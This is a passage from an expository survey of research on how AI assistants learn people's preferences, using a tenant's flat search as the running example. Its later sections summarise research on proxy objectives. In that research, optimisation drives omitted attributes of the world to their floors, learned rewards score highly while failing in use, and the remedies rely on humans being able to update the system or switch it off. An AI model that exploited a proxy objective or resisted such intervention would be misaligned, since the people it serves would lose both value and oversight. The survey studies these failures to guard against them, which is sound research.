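CAPE needs complete profiles from many people, which a new service doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to estimate a person's preferences instead. The model can't sensibly guess utility weights, which have no natural unit, so the prompt asks about trade-offs. In the flat search, it might ask how much more rent a tenant would pay for one more point of quiet. If the estimate is £50 and the weight on rent is −1.0 per £100, the weight on quiet is +0.5. The program represents the uncertainty in each estimate with a bell curve, which it updates by Bayes' rule as the person makes choices.

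Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of real people's choices, with 100 test users from each. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before seeing any of the test user's choices. The method in the last column uses a statistical model fitted to the choices of hundreds of other people, along with facts about the test user such as age and income.

| Choice | No prior knowledge | Language model, told only the task | Language model, also told about the person | Data on other people |
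|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss train, car or maglev | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London travel | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

When the language model was given facts about the person, its estimates improved accuracy by 5 to 40 points over no prior knowledge. The largest gains are slightly inflated because accuracy with no prior knowledge was below random guessing on the two travel datasets. Data on other people did better in every case, and a small survey was enough to match the language model. In log-loss, which also accounts for how confident the predictions were, the language model matched data from about 6 to 40 surveyed people. In accuracy, it matched data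 from about six people at most, except for beer, where it matched data from about 65.

The advantage can also disappear quickly. For London travel, electric cars and beer, the method with no prior knowledge caught up in accuracy after one observed choice.

In four of the seven datasets, telling the language model about the person made its predictions less accurate. Most of the model's value came from information about what people generally want in a car or a credit card. This agrees with CAPE's test, where the population average performed well, and here the evidence comes from real people.

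The language model was also far too confident in its estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each one, and they had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the program could learn from choices as fast as it did with a fixed, broad range. An assistant that trusted the original ranges would have little reason to ask the person anything.

We can learn little from these results about finding a short relevant set, because a bell curve gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, so every factor starts out mattering at least slightly. For a list of 30 factors, the assistant could also ask the language model for each factor's inclusion probability, then use its few questions on the factors whose probability is close to a half. The seven datasets don't test whether a language model can estimate such probabilities well.

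### When the assistant remembers too much

A preference that an assistant learned while helping the tenant find a flat may be irrelevant to its next task, and language models are poor at recognising this. Reusing what it learned therefore may not reduce the number of questions the assistant needs to ask.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models a request and a stored preference. The models had to decide whether to ignore the preference, take it into account alongside other suggestions, or let it determine the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. When ignoring the preference was right, people did so 86 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 28 per cent, GPT-5 12 per cent and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6 per cent, although the prompt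 told the models to consider whether the preference applied.

The task becomes harder as more preferences are stored. When three to eight preferences were stored and none was relevant, people correctly ignored all of them in 75 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 never ignored all of them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest and weakest of the four models did worst.

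Later tests point to the same problem. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on messages to third parties, where some of a user's preferences are out of place. The tenant may enjoy jokes from her assistant without wanting any in a letter to her landlord. Models that followed preferences more faithfully also applied them more often where they didn't belong, and neither stronger reasoning nor explicit instructions fully solved this. *PairPref* (2026) uses 1,227 pairs of situations to test when a preference should apply. Models often selected the appropriate replies, but when they wrote their own, they applied the preference in both situations.

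*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often failed to act appropriately on a preference even when they recalled it accurately. They failed most often because they had misunderstood the preference, not because they had forgotten it.

Feng and colleagues propose a remedy based on how people phrase requests. For each possible use of a stored preference, a language model generates the request the user would have made if they had wanted that use, and compares it with the actual request. For example, someone who wanted a strong rhythm to fall asleep to would probably have said so. The method also factors in how plausible each use is in general. It raised the share of preferences that models handled correctly from about 40 to 52 per cent, still far below what people manage. Because it treats silence as evidence, it can fail when people leave out something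 they think is obvious.

In the sparse model, these errors amount to assuming that the factors relevant to one task are relevant to all tasks. An assistant could instead use a remembered preference to raise a factor's inclusion probability without treating the factor as certain to matter. Suppose the tenant, who chose her flat partly for its quiet, now wants a hotel for a weekend in Lisbon. The assistant might give quiet a starting probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Asking "Does quiet matter this time too?" would then yield one bit of information, the maximum for a yes/no question.

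## What changes when the person does not yet know what matters to them?

The example so far has assumed that the tenant knows she chooses flats by rent, quiet and daylight. Suppose instead that she has only lived in bright flats. She knows how much rent and noise bother her, but not whether she would miss daylight. If the assistant asks, she can only guess, so the two of them have to discover her weights together.

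### Two sets of beliefs

In joint estimation, the person and the AI each hold a probability distribution over the same weights, but they update their distributions using different evidence.

| | Tenant | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | How each flat she visits feels to her | What she requests, chooses and says |
| Cannot observe | How a flat she hasn't visited would feel | How any flat feels to her |
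| Can influence | What the assistant believes, through her requests | What she experiences, through the flats it shows her |

Suppose both start with a probability of 0.2 that daylight matters to her, with a weight of +0.4 per hour if it does. Of two equally quiet flats, the bright one gets six hours of daylight and costs £1,000 a month, while the dark one gets one hour and costs £950. If she knew daylight mattered, the extra five hours would be worth £200 a month to her, and she would pick the bright flat 82 per cent of the time. If she knew it didn't, she would pick the dark one 62 per cent of the time. Since she doesn't know, she values the extra light at £40 a month on average and picks the dark flat 52 per cent of the time, whether or not she would miss the light.

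If she picks the dark flat, an assistant that assumes she knows her own weights lowers its probability that daylight matters to her from 0.20 to 0.07, and to below 0.01 after three such choices. An assistant that realises she is guessing leaves it at 0.20, because she is equally likely to make that choice whether or not daylight matters to her. The assistant therefore needs to estimate both her weights and what she believes about them.

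Some research on assistance games, in which the human and the AI share a reward that only the human can see, already models beliefs about beliefs. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, models a robot's belief about a person's preference and the person's estimate of that belief. The person infers what the robot probably believes from its actions, then chooses her own actions to correct that belief. But she knows her own preference throughout, so only the robot needs to learn it.

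### Which viewing informs both of them?

The assistant can help the tenant learn what matters to her by choosing which flat she visits next. The table uses made-up but plausible chances that she will dislike each flat, and applies Bayes' rule to the case where she dislikes it.

| Next viewing | Chance of dislike if daylight matters | Chance of dislike if it doesn't | Probability that daylight matters, after she dislikes it |
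|---|---|---|---|
| Another bright, quiet flat | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| A dark, noisy flat | 95% | 80% | 0.23 |
| The dark, quiet flat | 80% | 10% | 0.67 |

Only the dark, quiet flat lets her find out whether daylight matters to her, separately from noise. She learns little about daylight from the dark, noisy flat, because the noise would probably have put her off anyway, and nothing about it from the bright one.

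The probabilities in the last column are the tenant's. If she tells the assistant that she disliked the flat, it has the same evidence as she does and also reaches 0.67. If it only sees her choose the bright flat over the dark one afterwards, its probability rises from 0.20 to just 0.27, because she is still unsure and her choices are inconsistent. Both therefore learn most from the viewing if the assistant asks her afterwards how the flat felt. If it had asked before the viewing, she could only have guessed.

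The viewing also has an expected value of about £20 a month in rent. There is a 24 per cent chance that she dislikes the dark flat, and if she does, switching to the bright one makes her better off by an average of £83 a month.

An assistant that had treated her three earlier choices as informed would make too little use of this evidence. Its probability would start below 0.01 and rise to only about 0.05 after it learned that she disliked the dark flat.

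### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, developed a mathematical model of helping someone who learns what she likes by trying things. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. She has to balance trying new options against returning to the best one so far. The assistive version adds a robot, and each round has three steps:

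1. The person requests an option, based on what she has tried and how it went.
2. The robot sees the request and decides which option she actually gets.
3. The person experiences the reward, which the robot doesn't see.

A tenant who is new to a city and rents by the month, with the assistant making the bookings, would be in roughly this position. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total reward the tenant loses by not always using the best option.

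Chan and colleagues prove that if a person already knows which option is best and usually requests it, a robot can keep the expected total regret finite, however long they continue, by giving her whatever she has requested most often. Helping someone who is still learning which option is best is at least as hard as solving an ordinary bandit problem, where regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

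Following the most common request can also fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose the tenant knows that building A gives her a good month half the time. Building B, which is new to her, would give her one 80 per cent of the time, but her first month there goes badly by chance. If she then requests A and the assistant books it, she learns nothing more about B. She keeps requesting A, which remains her most common request, so the assistant keeps booking it and she never returns to B.

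The robot can avoid this failure if the person most often requests the option with the best average so far. It must try every option from time to time, at a decreasing rate, to do the exploring she would have skipped, and otherwise follow her most common request. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then falls to zero.

A person who searches badly alone can even be easier to help than one who searches well. Suppose each month is either good or bad, and the tenant requests the same building after a good month and a different one after a bad month. Alone, she would never settle, because a single bad month would make her leave even the best building. But the assistant can infer from each request exactly how the previous month went, so it can follow the best possible search strategy as if it had experienced the months itself.

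Chan and colleagues generalise this with a limit based on information. To choose the best of N options with a probability of error of at most f, the robot needs the person's requests to carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. For 32 flats and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is 3.75 bits. The requests can't supply those bits unless she has tried enough of the flats to know.

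### When the robot wrongly assumes she knows

Chan and colleagues simulated six people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Five had to learn the rewards, and the sixth already knew them. They trained a neural network to assist each one. The table shows how much total reward each person gained or lost with this help, compared with acting alone. A good round is worth 1.

| Simulated person | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumes she already knows |
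|---|---|---|
| Usually requests the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a good round, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each option as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Searches almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |
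| Already knows the rewards | +1.46 | +1.46 |

The robot that assumed people already knew what mattered to them left four of the five learners worse off than with no help. Even with the right model of the learner, the robot left the near-optimal searcher slightly worse off, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the robot's imperfect training.

In a separate test, an observer wrongly treated each learner as already informed. For three of the five learners, it gave the true rewards a lower probability density after seeing five requests than before seeing any.

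A robot helping a person who is still learning what she values also needs a model of how she learns. A robot trained to help the Thompson sampler reduced the first learner's reward by 2.18, while a robot trained to help the first learner helped all of the learners except the near-optimal one. Real people may not learn like any of these simulated learners, which Chan and colleagues call a major limitation.

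In a variant where the robot had to choose between acting itself and letting the person act, it first tried options on her behalf, then let her choose and watched, and finally used what it had learned. It tried options first only when it modelled her as still learning her own preferences. For the tenant, this would mean showing her a varied set of flats before inferring much from her requests.

The bandit model has no candidate factors, so it has to learn about each option separately. In the sparse model, one visit to a dark flat is evidence about every other dark flat. This should make the search much faster, as long as the person and the assistant can tell that the darkness was the problem.

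### What a change of mind reveals

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found that watching a learner can sometimes reveal more about their preferences than watching an expert. In their simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons. Button A usually gives her an apple and button B a banana, but the machine swaps the fruit with some probability.

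If that probability is a half, the buttons are equivalent. An expert knows this and presses at random, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A learner might press A, get a banana, and press A again. She is wrong to think the button made a difference, but her second press is evidence that she likes bananas. The observer sees which fruit she received, but not how much she enjoyed it.

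Giles and Chan then built a simulated problem with four possible reward functions, all of which lead an expert to behave identically, so even 500 expert demonstrations gave an observer no information about which was correct. When the demonstrations came from a learner whose actions were not too random, the observer became almost certain of the correct reward function.

This advantage depends on recognising that the person is learning. In a five-by-five grid world with 25 possible rewards, an observer starts by giving each reward a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 demonstrations, observers that mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, still gave the correct reward little more than 4 per cent. Errors about how the person learns mattered less. When the learner's learning parameter was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave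 the correct reward a probability of at least 20 per cent.

When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, the learner's earliest demonstrations misled it most. Giles and Chan note that this supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers collect data. But discarding early choices would also remove the evidence of how a person's choices changed. If the tenant requested cheap, dark flats before visiting one and bright flats afterwards, the switch is good evidence that daylight matters to her. To use that evidence, the assistant has to record what she had experienced by the time she made each choice.

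All of this evidence comes from simulations. The simulated learners update their estimates by simple formulas, whereas a real tenant who disliked a dark flat might blame the agent, the weather or her mood.

### Dialogue that prompts reflection

Some people can work out more of what matters to them by thinking about examples. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, or IRDA, to help people do this before it models their preferences. It works as follows:

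1. The system groups recorded examples of behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group. She judges each example and explains why.
2. A language model guesses which features she used and suggests others that she might consider.
3. She says whether those features matter. If her view has changed, she goes back and judges the examples again.
4. The system finds an example whose judgement it can't predict confidently and asks her about it.
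5. A language model reads the whole conversation and predicts her judgements of new examples.

CAPE asks about criteria one at a time. It has no equivalent of the third step because it assumes that the user's preferences exist before the questions start.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a shared orchard behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The table shows how well each method predicted their judgements. The orchard figures are adjusted so that random guessing scores 50 per cent.

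| Method | Orchard | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with explained examples but no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 of the person's own judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on up to 30 judgements from every participant | 48% | 77% |

In the orchard study, IRDA used only four examples per person and did better than the networks, which had much more data. In the car study, where people agreed more with one another, IRDA used six examples per person, and 30 ordinary judgements worked better than its dialogue.

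Together, the participants used 12 features to judge respect. One person relied only on whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three people used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set. For many, the effect of one feature also depended on another, which a simple weighted sum can't represent. For instance, an agent that stays out of other people's orchards might be respectful unless it leaves garbage in its own.

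Seven of the 21 people changed their views enough to judge the examples again, compared with one of the nine in the car study. In interviews, several said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise their definitions of respect.

Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection is beneficial, but the accuracy gain alone doesn't establish this. The full dialogue gave the language model more information about each person than the explained examples did, which could have improved predictions even if nobody had reflected. Participants also made their test judgements after the dialogue, so if a person adopted a feature the system suggested, their later judgements would be easier to predict.

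### Showing the person the current estimate

An assistant can also explain its current estimate of a person's weights so that the person can correct it. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this in a game where three robot scouts look for a safe route across a 400-tile map. The scouts have four aims: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the human commander is told the percentage weight of each aim.

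In each round, every scout proposes a plan and explains it using the team's current estimate of the weights. The commander accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts then update their estimate based on two assumptions. The first is that plans she accepts are more likely to fit her weights than plans she rejects. The second is that she is trying to teach them, so her combination of answers should move their estimate closer to her true weights than other combinations would.

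Three sets of weights have to converge: the commander's own, the robots' estimate of hers, and her impression of that estimate. If her impression is wrong, she may correct a mistake that the robots haven't made. Yuan and colleagues report that the robots could infer the commander's weights during play and make their estimate understandable to her. But some explanations improved how people interacted with the robots without making people feel that the robots understood their values better.

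The assistant might tell the tenant, "I'm ignoring daylight because you chose the dark flat three times." If she knows she cares about daylight, she can correct the assistant immediately. If she has never lived without it, the explanation may sound right to her. It can still help if it leads her to ask why she chose those flats, or to visit one. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this case, because their commanders knew the correct weights from the start.

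### Can a question create the preference it reports?

If the assistant asks, "Does daylight matter to you?" and the tenant says yes, she may be reporting a weight she already had, or she may be giving daylight a weight because the question made it seem important. Psychologists call the second case preference construction.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1971 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a lower chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. The way they were asked had changed how much they weighed the chance of winning against the size of the prize. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering instead of looking up one they already have.

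John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people tend to weigh advantages against disadvantages when they have few options and plenty of time. People are more likely to use shortcuts, such as ruling out every option that fails on one important attribute, when they have many options or little time. The factors that seem relevant can therefore depend on how an assistant presents the flats, even when the tenant and the flats are the same.

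One reply is that people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested this in 1979 by letting people play the bets for real money, but the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed that people do have consistent preferences, which they discover through practice and feedback. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are poor evidence of their preferences, and later answers are better. In a different reply, Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people can have lasting dispositions to like or dislike things they have never encountered, even if how they are asked also affects their answers.

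The dark flat fits both Plott's and Simonson's accounts. If the tenant feels gloomy there without anyone mentioning daylight, a question can't have caused the feeling. But people rent flats rarely, so she gets little of the repeated practice that Plott's account relies on, and she would get even less with a medical treatment she can have only once.

Leading questions could also make sparse preferences look much less sparse. Suppose three of the 30 factors matter to her. She says yes to all three, but because the questions are leading, she also says yes to 30 per cent of the others. If the assistant asks about the whole list, she will say yes to about 11 factors, and only 27 per cent of those answers will be right. The assistant could allow for this by treating a yes as modest evidence and checking whether the factor affects her later choices.

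That check catches a yes given only out of politeness, which doesn't affect her later choices. It can't detect a question that changes what she wants, because she will then choose by the new factor. The same problem limits what IRDA's interviews can show. When someone says a suggested feature changed her idea of respect, she may have noticed something she already cared about, or she may have adopted the suggestion. Blair and colleagues didn't randomly vary the suggestions between people, which would have shown how much the suggestions themselves mattered.

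Preference construction isn't always bad. A person who has never thought about a choice may need help forming a view, and most people would want a doctor to mention a side effect they hadn't considered. It seems safer for an assistant to let the person experience the options and describe them in her own words before it names a factor she hasn't mentioned.

### Helpers that never infer the objective

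A helper may not need to learn anyone's weights. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) study two agents who share an objective that only one of them knows. The helper sees the other agent's actions, but not the objective, its value or its slope, and adjusts its own actions over repeated rounds. Isa and colleagues prove that the helper reaches optimal behaviour without reconstructing the objective, assuming the objective has no abrupt changes in slope and no flat spots away from the optimum where the process could get stuck. They also tested the method with people and on a cart-pole balancing task.

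This avoids having to identify the relevant factors, because the helper doesn't need a list of them. But it doesn't produce a preference profile that the tenant could inspect or that another assistant could use for a different task. It also needs repeated interaction, and she may sign only one lease. Finally, it relies on her actions reflecting what is good for her. If she doesn't know that she would miss daylight, her actions can steer the helper towards a dark flat.

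### What recent assistance games assume

In most recent work on assistance games, the human also fully knows the goal. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the assistant has to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player wants. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost reward. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, and a search algorithm to plan with these predictions.

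With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The people whose play supplied the data for the simulated player could see the goal as a transparent blueprint over the game, so they did not have to discover what they wanted while building.

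Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people assemble pizzas with a robot. Their method assumes that each person's own actions are approximately the best for her preferences, and combines them with feedback she gives by pressing buttons. This speeds up learning in simulations, with a similar trend among real users. But if she tried an unfamiliar topping to find out whether she likes it, the method would treat her choice as evidence that she already does.

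Assuming that the person is deliberately teaching the robot makes this problem worse. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape that the human wants, the only sensible next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side or on top would do equally well. A side block is therefore at most twice as likely if she wants the first shape, and a robot that starts with probability b for that shape can raise it to no more than

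2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the limit is 0.33, so the robot builds the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show the robot can do better by assuming the human chooses her moves to inform it. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a side block identifies the first shape in one move. This works well for someone who knows which shape she wants. But if the tenant asked to see a dark flat out of curiosity, the same reasoning could lead an assistant to take her request to mean she doesn't need daylight.

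*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) comes closer to describing a person who needs help working things out. In its version of the game, the human doesn't know which acts would improve her current situation, so she sends the robot a set of her preferences and relies on its recommendations. But her uncertainty is about acts, and the robot still learns about her utility from the preferences she reports. A tenant who leaves out daylight because she has never missed it would therefore mislead the robot.

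Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for repeated assistance games in which the human sees her current preference at the start of each round, while the assistant sees only her action and their shared reward. With the right learning algorithms, the pair can approach about 63 per cent of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In general, halving the bound on the pair's average shortfall from that target takes about 16 times as many rounds. It takes about four times as many if they agree in advance on a code that links her actions to the assistant's strategies.

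The guarantees don't cover preferences that depend on earlier rounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn in that case. The tenant falls outside the guarantees either way. If the visit to the dark flat revealed a weight she already had, she didn't know her preference at the start. If it gave her a new weight, her preference depended on which flat the assistant showed her.

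## What happens when a factor that matters is left out?

A preference model can miss a factor by giving it a weight of zero or by leaving it off its list of factors.

Suppose every flat the assistant has shown the tenant scores 8 for quiet, one of the three factors she cares about. Quiet then cancels out of every comparison, and her choices contain no evidence about it. An ℓ1 penalty therefore sets its weight to exactly zero, the same weight it gives the balcony, which she ignores. A spike-and-slab prior distinguishes the two factors, because the inclusion probability for quiet stays at its starting value of 0.10 while the balcony's falls as she keeps choosing without regard to balconies.

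Two equally bright flats then come on the market. Flat C costs £950 a month and scores 2 for quiet, and flat D costs £1,000 and scores 8. The assistant gives quiet zero weight, so it recommends flat C, which saves her £50 a month. Six points of quiet are worth £300 a month to her, so flat C leaves her £250 a month worse off than flat D.

Now suppose she also has asthma and can't live in a damp flat, but the listings site doesn't record damp. The model can't learn a weight for damp from any number of comparisons, because damp isn't one of its factors. Her refusals of damp flats can still distort the other weights. If damp flats tend to have old kitchens, the assistant will conclude that she likes new kitchens, and sooner or later it will send her to a damp flat with a new one. Showing her a noisy flat would correct the zero weight on quiet, but to account for damp, the assistant has to be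 able to add new factors to its model.

A factor can also be partly left out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty objectives into three types: those that give the right concerns the wrong relative importance, those that measure a concern by the wrong quantity, and those that measure it over too narrow a range. Giving quiet a weight of zero is an extreme case of wrong importance. Judging quiet by the distance to the nearest road uses the wrong quantity, and measuring noise only at midday covers too narrow a range.

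### Why a wrong zero is expensive

If an assistant has one weight wrong and picks the better of two flats by its own estimate, the tenant's loss can be no larger than

error in the weight × difference between the flats on that factor.

When the assistant drops a factor, the error in that factor's weight is the whole weight. Quiet has a weight of 0.5 and is scored on a ten-point scale, so the loss from dropping it can reach 5.0, or £500 a month. If the assistant instead keeps the balcony by mistake, with a weight of 0.1 picked up by chance, the loss can't exceed £10. Further comparisons also tend to shrink the balcony's weight, but an assistant that has dropped quiet has no reason to collect evidence about it.

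The table gives the tenant's regret from a single choice between flats C and D.

| Recommendation | Regret if quiet matters | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C, cheap and noisy | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Flat D, dearer and quiet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An assistant that maximises average utility should recommend flat D whenever the inclusion probability for quiet is above one in six. At 0.10 it would still pick flat C, but it would allow a 10% chance that quiet matters to the tenant. It would then have a reason to ask about noise, because a truthful answer would be worth £25 a month on average. If the probability were exactly zero, the assistant would calculate that asking was worth nothing, and Bayes' rule could not raise the probability whatever the tenant did afterwards.

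Minimax regret protects her without using probabilities. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009), in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, apply this rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, to recommending products. For each option x, the program imagines an adversary who picks the weights w, from the set W that the evidence still allows, and a rival option x′:

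max regret(x) = the largest value of U(x′; w) − U(x; w), over all w in W and all x′.

It then recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is flat D. The rule can be too cautious, since it would choose flat D even if only one tenant in a thousand cared about noise. With 27 doubtful factors, the maximum regret depends on the worst combination of all of them, so the tenant may end up with a worse flat to guard against tastes that she almost certainly doesn't have.

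### What optimisation does to an omitted factor

The worst flat on the site limits the harm an assistant can do by choosing from listings, but a system that can change the world has no such limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot that acts for her. She can tell the robot about fewer than L of them. The objective she gives it is a proxy, a stand-in for her real utility, and ignores the remaining attributes. They assume that

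- her utility is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up;
- each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall;
- the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and the robot pushes it as high as it will go;
- for any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

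The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot settles in a state where an omitted attribute is still above its floor.
2. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources for an attribute in the proxy, and the proxy would rise. So the robot can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its floor.
3. Pick any level of utility, however low. Among the achievable states at or above that level, one has the highest proxy value.
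4. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and raise the proxy further, as long as the attribute's floor is low enough to leave room.
5. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state at or above the chosen level of utility. A robot that keeps raising the proxy eventually passes the old maximum, and the human's utility is then below the chosen level.

The chosen level could be anything, so only the floors limit her loss. This holds whichever attributes she puts in the proxy and whatever algorithm the robot uses. It is a formal result similar to Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile.

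In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a recommender system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is very hard to measure. If the system starts with values of 2, 2, 6 and 6, optimisation could go like this:

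| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best point for the designers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best point for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises and then falls below where it began, but designers who watched only the proxy would see steady progress, because the proxy rises throughout. The example is milder than the theorem because the budget counts the square of each attribute, so pushing an attribute below zero also uses up the budget and gains the system nothing.

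The theorem assumes that all L attributes matter to the human, so it is not an objection to sparsity itself. A sparse model can leave out the balcony without harming the tenant, because she doesn't care about it. The danger is that a model includes only two of the three factors she cares about and treats the list as complete.

The theorem may also not apply to her weighted sum. If a builder could always swap one point of quiet for one more hour of daylight, and the hour were worth more to her, she would gain from every swap. The theorem requires diminishing returns or rising costs, so that trades that help at first eventually do harm. Real flats probably have both, because each extra hour of daylight is worth less to her and is harder to build.

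Existing listings can produce a small version of the same effect. If landlords charge less for noisy flats, an assistant that searches for the cheapest bright flat will tend to find a noisy one.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the listed attributes correctly when the others are held fixed. This is difficult because the robot has to protect many things that nobody has named. Some researchers approximate this remedy by penalising any large change to the world.

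The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could ruin an omitted attribute between updates for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest policy with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise a listed one.

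The human should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resources spent on an attribute. At the start of the recommender example, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.10, and the designers should stop the system. Updating the proxy guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough between check-ins and doesn't stop the human from intervening.

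Neither remedy alone is sure to reach the best state, but combining them is, if returns diminish and costs rise. At each check-in, the human lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot shifts resources between them while holding everything else constant. This continues until all the sensitivities are equal.

The human in this model knows her own utility and can see the whole state of the world, but a learner would have to estimate both. The example also shows why a set of relevant factors can go out of date. Revenue and engagement belonged in the set when they were at 2, but not once they reached 5. Similarly, a tenant in an expensive flat may think mostly about rent and notice the noise only after the assistant finds her somewhere cheap.

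### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

When a factor is left out, something else often takes its place. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies how this happens in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, the researchers used a known reward function to generate 52,326 comparisons between robot movements. They trained a neural network to predict these comparisons, then trained a robot to maximise the network's reward. As a baseline, they trained another robot on the known reward function itself.

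| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robots can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the failing robot folded its arm and spun, yet it scored 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the robot trained on the true reward.

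In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference in position. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference becomes negative behind the head, so the learned reward was higher there than at the mouth.

Tien and colleagues also added distractors to the reaching network's inputs. These are inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, that don't affect the true reward. Performance fell almost linearly as the number of distractors grew. This supports sparse models, since a network that gave the distractors no weight would have done better. Across their experiments, however, accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted performance poorly, and some models with over 99 per cent accuracy still produced bad behaviour.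 An assistant therefore can't confirm that it has the right factors just by predicting more choices of the same kind.

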